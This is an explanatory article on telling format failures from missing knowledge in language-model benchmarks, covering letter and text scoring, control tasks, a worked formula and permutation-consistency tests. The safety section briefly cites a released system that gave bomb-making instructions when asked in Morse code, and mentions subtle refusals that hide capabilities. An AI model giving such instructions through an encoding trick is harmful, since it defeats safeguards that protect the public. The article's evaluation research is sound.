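# Checking Format Skills Before Blaming Missing Knowledge in Language-Model Benchmarks

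## Why a wrong answer need not mean missing knowledge

Researchers measure and compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice exams because a program can grade them easily. One question reads "What is the quotient of 1,224/9?" and offers the options A. 135, B. 136, C. 1,215 and D. 1,360. The correct choice is B. Wei, Chen and Luo (2024), in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, put this question to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and it chose A. When they let it answer freely, it wrote "Answer: 136".

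A model that can solve a division problem may still answer it wrongly on a multiple-choice benchmark, which would record an error in arithmetic. To earn the point, the model has to read the question, work out an answer, find the letter of that answer and output the letter in a form the grader accepts. It can fail at any of these steps, and only some of those failures involve division.

### From question to graded answer

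A language model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation, so the model must first treat the text as a question to be answered. Wei and colleagues asked another model, Alpaca-13B, in which urban US setting one would expect to find planned communities. The model repeated the question when writing freely but picked the right letter, B for suburbs, on the multiple-choice version.

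Next the model has to work out the answer, which here means doing the arithmetic. A model that subtracts 9 instead of dividing by it gets 1,215, which is option C. A slip in the last digit of the long division gives 135. Arithmetic questions are meant to test for these mistakes.

The model must then match 136 to the letter B. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called this skill symbol binding and described a case where GPT-3 lacked it. In a question with pizza, lollipop and French beans as options, GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A, which stood for pizza. When they reversed the order, so that A stood for French beans, GPT-3 still gave A the highest probability.

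Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that two models answering multiple-choice school science questions chose an answer and found its letter at different points in the computation. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information off a model's internal activations. Right after the last option, a probe could already identify the chosen option. To test whether the probes were detecting the option or its letter, they reassigned the letters and left the option texts in place. At the end of the option list, the probes still found the position of the chosen text but no longer its letter. The letter became readable only in late layers, where the model was about to answer. A model could therefore choose the right option but give the wrong letter. Both models were fairly small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones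 may work differently.

Last, the model has to give its choice in a form the grading program recognises. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical rule. The program looks for phrases such as "Option C is correct", then for a letter from A to D standing alone in the final sentence, and marks the reply wrong if it finds neither. Under that rule, "The quotient is 136" is marked wrong. A reply ending "A quick division gives 136" might count as a choice of option A, because the word "A" stands alone.

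Replies fail on format more often when a test has more formatting requirements. *ABCD* (2026) reports that most models followed the requested format in about 98% of their outputs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Format errors are more likely in replies with many parts. The grader in *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics-olympiad problems, compared answers by position, so a model that left out one line could lose credit for correct items further down. Researchers first noticed format problems in weak models, but stronger models evidently still have them. Light clean-up of the raw contest outputs, such as removing stray item labels, raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

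### Letter scoring, text scoring and free generation

Evaluators can grade the division question in three ways, and the steps a model must complete differ among them.

Letter scoring tests a model without having it write a reply. The evaluator supplies the question, the options and the word "Answer:", then compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token (the unit of text that a model predicts, a word or part of one). The most probable letter counts as the answer. Every question therefore gets a readable answer, but a model that was about to write "136" or "Let me divide" also gets a letter, perhaps one to which it gave almost no probability. Some evaluators instead take the most probable token from the whole vocabulary, and then a model that begins with anything except the right letter fails the question.

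Text scoring, also called cloze scoring, does away with the letters. The evaluator shows the question without the options and computes how probable the model finds each option's wording as a continuation. For a question q and an option s made up of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, this probability is

P(s | q) = P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | q, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | q, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

and the option with the largest value wins. Each further token multiplies in another number no greater than one, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Evaluators can correct for length by taking the nth root. Another correction divides by the probability of the same wording after a bare "Answer:", with no question before it, so that common phrases lose their head start. The choice of correction matters a good deal. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Robinson and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy at 35.0% with raw probabilities,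 46.8% with the nth root and 57.4% with the division. GPT-3 knew the same amount of science each time.

Robinson and colleagues also object that text scoring does not separate how likely an answer is to be correct from how likely its wording is. A model asked which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth* may give Shakespeare's line a low probability just because its wording is unusual. The model also cannot compare the options, because it never sees them together.

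In free generation, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer from it. This comes closest to ordinary use, but the extraction rule affects the score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three rules on the same set of outputs to mathematics problems. Searching for a prescribed marker found 1,159 correct answers, and taking the last number found 1,192. A looser set of patterns found only 720 because it also matched intermediate arithmetic.

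Wei and colleagues compared several scoring methods on 24 models and 11 benchmarks. MPT-7B, an open model without instruction tuning (further training on requests and suitable replies), averaged 36.0% with letter scoring and 52.3% with text scoring. LLaMA-2-70B averaged 75.2% with letter scoring and 59.0% with text scoring. The gap between the two models was therefore about 39 points with letter scoring but only 7 with text scoring. At least some of MPT-7B's errors under letter scoring cannot have come from missing knowledge, and text scoring evidently understated what LLaMA-2-70B could do.

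### MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP

The best-known exam of this type is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Many came from practice material for real exams. They reported that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% and estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. The guessing floor, the accuracy expected from random choice, is 25%. According to *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), practitioners widely read the single overall score as a measure of general capability.

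Hendrycks and colleagues used letter scoring for MMLU. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses the same questions but requires an exact match with the correct choice, so two MMLU scores for one model may have been measured differently.

The first MMLU results show that a low score can be hard to interpret. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. A model that knows nothing about the 57 subjects should score near 25%, but so should a well-informed model that cannot match answers to letters. The smallest version of UnifiedQA, a model with earlier training on question-answering datasets, scored 29.3% with about a forty-fifth as many parameters as the smallest GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues graded it by how much its written output overlapped with the options. Its earlier training may have taught it how to handle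 questions, facts needed to answer them, or both.

HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), is a set of 164 handwritten programming problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. One easy problem is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The grader runs the code against an average of 7.7 tests per problem and accepts any program that passes. The code can therefore be worded differently and still pass, but the output has to run. A correct function surrounded by explanation will crash unless the grader removes the explanation first. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar set, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), with 974 short Python tasks for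 entry-level programmers and three tests for each.

### Format failure, knowledge failure and other causes

A format failure is a wrong or unusable answer caused by the form of the test rather than its subject matter, as when a model correctly divides 1,224 by 9 to get 136 but outputs A, the wrong letter. A knowledge failure is a wrong answer caused by lacking the knowledge or understanding the question is meant to test, such as how to do that division. Even the opening example is hard to classify with certainty, since the model may have chosen the wrong letter for its answer or may have settled on 135 once it saw that number in the list. Wei and colleagues mainly blame weak instruction tuning and badly designed options for such cases.

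Cognitive scientists have long drawn a similar distinction between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They call the assumption that failure on a test always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". In one of their examples, an evaluator testing grammar can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with 1 or 2 for the better sentence, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The probability check often gives the better result, because making an explicit judgment about the sentences is an extra task on top of telling good grammar from bad.

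Whether a skill is part of the format or part of the ability being tested depends on the purpose of the test. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter-string puzzles, in which a model must continue a pattern by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance fell when they scrambled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which models do poorly without tools. The errors are evidence against the tested ability if counting is part of it, but not if counting is incidental.

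Some wrong answers belong to neither class, since the question itself may be faulty. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) lists wrong answer keys, several correct options, ambiguity and missing context among the defects of existing datasets. Austin and colleagues repaired vague descriptions and odd tests in MBPP by hand, and their model's score on 100 problems that appear in both the original and repaired versions rose from 63% to 79%.

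A model may also refuse to answer. The worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is a scanner that searches the records of a cybersecurity test for refusals, because a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model could have done the task.

A model may also answer wrongly because it runs out of output space, the limit on how much text it can produce. This explanation became disputed after *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models collapse on larger versions of certain puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With N disks it takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 255 moves for 8 disks and 32,767 for 15. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes preliminary tests in which several models, given 15 disks and allowed to write a program instead of listing the moves, succeeded with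 very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lack of space is unlikely to explain the failures on smaller puzzles in the original study, because with 8 disks the first wrong move came at around move 40, long before space could run out. That argument does not cover 15 disks, a size the study left out. The program doesn't settle the question either, because a model that can write down a well-known procedure may still make mistakes when carrying it out.

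Grading programs can record some of these causes separately. The one in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) distinguishes between wrong answers, replies with no extractable answer, and crashes or timeouts. All of these still count as incorrect in the accuracy figure, which is the number most readers see.

### Who needs the distinction

A developer who sees a low score has to decide what to change. More medical training data will not help a model that gives the right drug by name when the grader accepts only a letter, but a different prompt, a better parser or some practice with the format might. In the IOL-AI contest, the three best teams asked their models for answers only and put their effort into parsers.

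Researchers need to distinguish a wrong answer from missing knowledge before they claim that a model does not understand something. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Comparisons between models can also mislead, and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that extra demands matter especially when the models differ in capacity. The opposite mistake is to excuse every failure and see human-like abilities everywhere, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses as anthropomorphism.

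A misleadingly low score matters more in safety evaluation, because it may falsely signal that a dangerous ability is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that was found, only after release, to give bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators may underestimate capabilities that a model does not display under default settings. It advises them to read the transcripts of failed runs for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. Such reading can change the result considerably. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026),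 the original evaluations on τ-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, drew out only half of the agents' capability.

However, reading replies takes time, and letter scoring leaves no written reply to read. Some benchmark designers therefore use a screen, a set of prior-skill checks that a model must pass before anyone interprets its low scores as missing understanding. An entry requirement is a check done once on the whole model, such as a minimum score on MMLU or HumanEval. CodeReviewQA, a 2025 benchmark on code review, set such requirements for 72 models. A control task keeps the benchmark's format but fills it with content that every tested model can already handle. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used items such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow, grey, blue and pink as the options, so the model only had to find the right letter. An item-level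 gate checks the prior skill on each question and scores the model's answer to that question only if the model passes.

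## The reasoning that lets a check separate the two causes

A benchmark score depends on both what a model knows and how well it handles the format, so one score cannot separate the two. Combining it with a score from a control task can, under certain assumptions.

### One score and two unknowns

Let k be the chance that the model knows the answer to a question, f the chance that it can express an answer in the required format, and c the guessing floor, which is 0.25 with four options. Suppose also that k and f are independent, so that format trouble is equally likely on questions the model knows and on those it does not. The model then knows the answer and manages to express it on a share kf of the questions. On the rest it guesses and is right with chance c. Its expected accuracy is

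accuracy = kf + (1 − kf)c

A model with k = 0.8 and f = 0.5 has most of the required knowledge but mishandles the format half the time. Its kf is 0.4, so its accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. A model with k = 0.5 and f = 0.8 has much less of the knowledge and handles the format better, but its kf is also 0.4, so it gets the same score. Adding more questions of the same kind does not help tell the two models apart, because k and f enter the formula only as a product.

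On a control task, such as questions about the colour of corn, k is close to 1 and the formula shrinks to f + (1 − f)c. Solving for f gives

f = (control accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

The model with the format problem would score 62.5% on the control, so f = 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. Its benchmark score of 55% gives kf = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.4, so k = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The other model would score 85% on the control, so f = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 and k = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

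The control has to be fairly large for this to work. With 200 control questions, a score of 62.5% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 points, so the estimate of k could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.97. With 1,000 questions the range is 0.74 to 0.87. Neither range includes the error in the benchmark score. If f is close to 0, no number of questions is enough, because the model scores about 25% on both tasks whatever it knows.

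### Four assumptions

The calculation assumes that f is the same on the control and the benchmark, that k and f are independent, that wrong answers are random guesses, and that the model is trying to answer. The table shows how the estimate changes when one of these assumptions fails. In every row, the model knows 80% of the answers and scores 62.5% on the control.

| What happens on the benchmark | Benchmark accuracy | Estimated k |
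|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 55% | 0.80 |
| The format is harder than on the control (f = 0.4) | 49% | 0.64 |
| Format trouble falls on known questions as often as possible | 47.5% | 0.60 |
| Format trouble falls on unknown questions as often as possible | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| Instead of guessing, the model always picks a tempting wrong option | 40% | 0.40 |
| The model rules out two wrong options before guessing | 70% | 1.20 |
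| The model refuses a quarter of the questions | 41% | 0.43 |

A value of k above 1 is impossible and would alert an evaluator to a problem. The other wrong estimates all look plausible.

Control questions tend to be short, while benchmark questions may include long passages of code and several instructions, so f may well be lower on the benchmark. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes models that skip requirements or mix up correspondences as the number of simultaneous conditions grows. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each question about a chain of front/behind relations in two equivalent ways. GPT-4.1 was right on both versions or wrong on both in 97.5% of pairs at chain length 4, but in only 67.3% at length 1,024. Its average accuracy at the longer length was 73.1%, but it got both versions right only 56.8% of the time. A control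 made of short chains would have suggested that presentation hardly matters. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing, though, since a model that guesses can also answer the two versions differently. In CodeReviewQA, too, the f measured in the entry checks did not hold on the benchmark.

Independence is doubtful because weak knowledge may be easier to disrupt. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Each item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model was right if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. They scored the post-trained models inside a chat template, so the format changed as well. Gemma 4 lost 14.5% of the items after post-training. Its median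 margin on those items had been 5.0 in log probability, compared with 8.0 on the items it kept. If format trouble also mainly affects answers that a model knows weakly, the model will lose more of its correct answers on the benchmark than the control predicts, and the estimate of k will be too low.

Wrong answers can also be systematic. In the n-back task, a test of working memory, the subject sees a sequence of items and says whether each one matches the one n steps earlier. GPT-3.5 did badly at two and three steps, and one study concluded that its working memory was limited. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models' errors fit a version of the task with a different number of steps. The models had apparently misunderstood the instructions, even with detailed explanations and demonstrations.

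The assumption that the model is trying has a parallel in animal research. In the mirror test, researchers put a visible mark on an animal and watch whether it uses a mirror to remove it. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself but not care about the mark. Likewise, a language model might refuse questions on dangerous chemistry but answer every question about colours, and the control would not reveal the difference.

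### What passing and failing show

If a model scores close to 100% on the control, f is close to 1 there. A low benchmark score is then unlikely to come from demands that the two tasks share, such as matching answers to letters, and missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. But the model may still have trouble with something only the benchmark requires, such as reading long inputs.

When a model fails the control, its low benchmark score is weak evidence that it does not know the material, but the failure is no evidence that it does. If the control score is well above the guessing floor, the evaluator can estimate k from the formula. Otherwise, the evaluator has to either change the format and test again or leave the benchmark score uninterpreted.

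We can learn little from either result about correct answers, which a model may reach by a route the designers did not intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and applies the same transformation to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words, which gave them evidence of understanding separate from the finished grid.

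When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as images, it produced the right output grid on 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule on 40.0%. It had trouble reading the size of the grids, so accuracy understated what it had worked out. With the grids written as numbers, o3 got about three quarters right, slightly more than the human participants' 73%. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because roughly 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids could not be classified. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but accuracy can either understate or overstate what the same model has worked out.

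### Control questions for children and animals

Developmental psychologists have long had to decide what a child's wrong answer means. In the early 1980s, Wimmer and Perner told children about a boy named Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out. They then asked the children to point to where Maxi would look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that in the original study, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9.

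A child who points to the green cupboard, where the chocolate really is, may not yet understand that people can have false beliefs. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* contrasts this explanation with another, that young children lack the executive function the task requires. Executive function includes the ability to hold back an impulse, such as pointing to the chocolate's real location. The child may also have lost track of the story, so researchers add control questions, such as where the chocolate was at the start and where it is now, and usually leave out the answers of children who get these wrong. An item-level gate applies the same rule to a benchmark question.

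Researchers can also remove some of the demands. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes an experiment by Setoh and colleagues with children aged two and a half. In their story, Emma's brother takes her apple from its container to an unknown place, which makes children less inclined to answer with the apple's real location. The children also practised answering "where" questions by pointing to one of two pictures. They then pointed more often than chance to the container where Emma would look. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) studied 230 children aged 3 to 6 and removed the need to overcome the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge influence one's view of what others know. The younger children then passed as often as the older ones.

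An easier test may, however, measure something simpler. Three-year-olds in *Epistemology for Beginners* answered 22% of standard false-belief questions correctly but did much better when they were told that a puppet was mistaken and had to infer where an object really was. This inference requires some grasp of error, though perhaps less than predicting what a mistaken person will do. Results from older children are also disputed. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, discuss findings that 4- and 5-year-olds fail modified false-belief tasks and even true-belief tasks. Some psychologists attribute these failures to a conceptual gap that the standard test hides, and others to the odd test situation.

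Melanie Mitchell recounts a famous case of the opposite mistake from animal research in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a 2025 lecture. Clever Hans, a German horse, tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof, and a commission judged the ability genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping.

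Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked 17 open language models for shortcuts of this kind by giving them 192 versions of the false-belief story. In half of the versions, the main character sees the object being moved and so has a true belief. They also varied the last sentence, which read either "X thinks the book is in the" or "X goes to get the book from the". The word "thinks" improved the models' answers when the belief was false and made them worse when it was true. The models had probably learned that people often say "thinks" when someone is mistaken. An evaluator who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would have overrated the models.

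### Smaller models pay a larger penalty

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank applied the developmental argument to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty in a test that isn't part of the ability being tested. For example, turning sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Such demands affect younger children more than older ones, and Hu and Frank expected them to affect smaller models more than larger ones. They tested four abilities, each in two ways.

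| Ability | Lower-demand test | Higher-demand test |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning: continue a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Write the digits |
| Reflective reasoning: resist a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Write the answer |
| Word prediction: finish a passage | Measure the last word's probability after the passage | Measure it after a prompt that asks which word comes next |
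| Grammar: prefer "that chair" to "that chairs" | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Ask which is better, 1 or 2 |

Hu and Frank used 13 base models, without instruction tuning, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction, they subtracted the log probability in the higher-demand test from the log probability in the lower-demand test. For the other tasks, they converted each accuracy p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting.

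The gap shrank as models grew, and the effect was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. Pythia was an exception, as its gap stayed fairly flat across sizes in both reasoning tasks and in grammar. Hu and Frank suggest that this may be because Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much data as the other models. They also tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training, and the ability appeared earlier on the lower-demand tests.

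One of the reflective problems concerns a chair and a coat that together cost $13, with the chair costing $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting kind of answer, so their errors were not random guesses.

Comparing a model's scores on choosing and writing answers can make lucky guesses look like hidden ability. With two options, a model that knows nothing would score about 50% when choosing and about 0% when writing, because it would hardly ever write the right answer by luck. The grammar comparison is safer because the chance score is 50% in both versions.

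Chen and Jumelet repeated the grammar comparison on 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. In the seven languages with the most web text, the smallest Gemma 3 base model, with 1 billion parameters, was 47.3 points more accurate when scored by sentence probability than when asked to answer 1 or 2. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the gap was 7.0 points. This matches the pattern Hu and Frank found and suggests that the problem they described is fading in larger models. However, the post-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters still had a gap of 21.9 points across all languages.

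The gap was reversed in the largest post-trained Gemma 4 model, which scored 82.3% when asked and 76.1% by sentence probability. Its sentence-probability score had been 85.6% before post-training. Measuring probabilities is therefore not always the purer test, and the better choice may depend on how developers trained the model.

The gap was small at every size in the languages with the least web text, but for a different reason. Post-trained Gemma 3 models scored close to chance in those languages with either method. When k is near 0, so is the product kf, and changing f barely changes the score.

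### Comparing models with people

Millière and Rathkopf use Hu and Frank's result to support a broader argument about comparing models with people. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance but is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Researchers may overlook such a demand because people find it easy, as with replying "1" or "2". The same demand can be hard for a model, because which tasks are trivial depends on how the system works. A fair comparison therefore has to place similar auxiliary demands on people and models, and asking both the same questions may not do that.

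They also describe two causes of failure other than the task's wording. The first is that a model may have too little computation available. An experimental model called Huginn had to fill the blank in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, where the maker "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", but with more steps it chose "glow sticks". The second cause is interference. A small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic with remainders) can learn a general method and still make mistakes because memorised answers interfere with it.

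One reply is that coping with a test's demands may be part of the ability, as in the dispute over counting in letter-string puzzles. A person using a chatbot, for instance, sees only the judgment the chatbot gives when asked, not the probabilities it assigns to whole sentences. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion does not settle this, because evaluators must decide what the ability is before they can apply it. That decision also determines what belongs in k and what belongs in f.

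Their argument also applies to correct answers. They reject what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it solves a problem differently from people. They care whether the method generalises. By that standard, an unintended ConceptARC rule would count against a model only if it fails on new cases, as some do. On a puzzle where the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number standing for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test.

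### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call a construct. A medical exam has less construct validity if part of the score depends on handling lettered options. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Of these benchmarks, 40.0% used multiple-choice questions at least in part, and 21.1% required structured output such as JSON, a data format with strict punctuation. Only 53.4% came with evidence of their construct validity.

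One of their eight recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. If a benchmark has a strict format or complex instructions, they advise designers to test separately whether the model can follow them, and to allow retries. They also suggest testing separately for background knowledge that the benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and adjusting scores for what the model lacks. Designers who use a language model to extract answers should also check that the extraction is accurate. Retrying after an unreadable reply removes a format failure, but retrying after a wrong answer also gives the model another chance to guess.

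Bean and colleagues treat some format skills as part of the ability being measured. Some benchmarks define agentic capability, the ability to carry out tasks independently, as a combination of skills that includes producing structured output, so a format error is a failure of the ability itself. For composite abilities like this one, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately so that readers can see which part failed.

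Designers can also compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard criteria. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Shared formats complicate both criteria. Two multiple-choice mathematics exams may agree partly because both depend on skill with that format, and a multiple-choice history exam may agree with them for the same reason. Agreement between a multiple-choice mathematics exam and one with written answers is better evidence that both measure mathematics.

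## Testing whether a model can match answers to letters

A model with symbol binding should keep its answer when the options are reordered. If it calculates that 1,224 divided by 9 is 136, it should reply B when 136 is labeled B and D when it is labeled D. Robinson and colleagues built a test on this idea. The evaluator presents the same question with its options in every possible order and counts how often the model picks the same answer text, which requires no answer key.

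### Counting agreement across option orders

N options can be ordered in N! ways, so three options have 6 orders and four have 24. For each order, the evaluator looks up the text beside the letter the model chose. Suppose the evaluator asks which planet is closest to the Sun and gets these answers.

| A | B | C | Letter chosen | Text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Venus | Mars | A | Mercury |
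| Mercury | Mars | Venus | A | Mercury |
| Venus | Mercury | Mars | B | Mercury |
| Mars | Mercury | Venus | B | Mercury |
| Venus | Mars | Mercury | A | Venus |
| Mars | Venus | Mercury | A | Mars |

The model picked Mercury in four of the six orders, Venus in one and Mars in one. The proportion of plurality agreement (PPA) for a question is the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer text, here 4/6, or 67%. The model never picked C, so it missed Mercury in the two orders that put Mercury last. If it picks the same wrong text in all six orders of a second question, the PPA for that question is 100%, and the average over the two questions is 83%.

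In general, let n(q, t) be the number of orders of question q in which the model picks text t. For a set D of questions with N options each,

PPA = (1 / |D|) × Σ over q of [ max over t of n(q, t) ] / N!

Some researchers use the same measure under another name. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), for example, calls it consistency.

### The 2022 results

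Robinson and colleagues measured PPA for seven models on 100 four-option science questions from OpenBookQA, which took 2,400 prompts per model. Codex and the larger of two InstructGPT models had much higher PPA than the others. Both are versions of GPT-3 with further training, Codex on program code and InstructGPT on following instructions. GPT-3 had about half their PPA. PPA was close to 25% for GPT-2, for the smaller InstructGPT model, and for CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 with further training on code.

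Size did not fully explain the ranking, since GPT-3 beat the larger Jurassic-1. Training on code did not explain it either, because CodeParrot was hardly better than GPT-2. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised PPA for all the models, especially GPT-3.

Robinson and colleagues then compared letter scoring with text scoring for the three strongest models, using five worked examples and all 500 OpenBookQA questions.

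| Model | Accuracy with letter scoring | Accuracy with the best text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 57.4% |
| InstructGPT (larger) | 77.4% | 58.4% |
| Codex | 83.0% | 65.6% |

GPT-3 did better without letters, while the other two models did better with them. Codex scored 8 points higher than GPT-3 under text scoring and 42 points higher under letter scoring. Codex's additional training was only on Python files, which are unlikely to contain that much school science, so most of the 42 points probably came from better handling of the format. Robinson and colleagues suggest that models learn symbol binding from code because programs constantly refer to values by name or list position.

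### What a random chooser scores

Robinson and colleagues gave the baseline for PPA as 1/N, or 25% with four options. This is also the lowest possible score. A model picks one of N texts in each of the N! orders, so it must pick its most frequent choice in at least 1/N of them. A model that always answers A scores exactly 1/N, because each text appears beside A equally often.

A model that chooses at random in each order scores higher, because random choices rarely divide evenly among the three texts. With three options and six orders, there are 3⁶ = 729 equally likely sequences of choices, which can be sorted by how many of the six choices go to each text.

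| Division of the six choices | Number of sequences | Largest count | Sequences × largest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 36 | 5 | 180 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 360 | 3 | 1,080 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Total | 729 | | 2,358 |

The average largest count is 2,358 / 729 = 3.23 out of six, so a random chooser has an expected PPA of 53.9%. With four options and 24 orders, the average largest count is 8.60, which gives an expected PPA of 35.8%. A random chooser would pick each of the four options exactly six times on fewer than 1% of questions.

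A PPA above 1/N is therefore only weak evidence that a model can match answers to letters. On three-option questions, a model can score well above 1/N and still be less consistent than a random chooser would be. This is true of CodeLlama-34B's score of 50.2%, which *CodeReviewQA* (2025) lists as a gain of 16.9 points over 1/N.

The correct chance level also changes what we can conclude from the 2022 results. Random choice would give a PPA of about 36%, so models with a PPA near 25% must have been following letters or positions on most questions. A PPA of 36% is harder to interpret, because it could come from choosing at random or from answering A on six questions out of seven and picking the same answer text in every ordering on the seventh.

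### Stable wrong answers and unstable guesses

A model that always picks the longest option has a PPA of 100%, provided no two options tie for length, even if it ignores the question. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that PPA doesn't measure whether the answers are right. This is an advantage in a format check, because the model in this example can match its chosen option to its letter. But it is a problem if readers take a high PPA as a sign that the answers can be trusted, an inference that *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) also questions.

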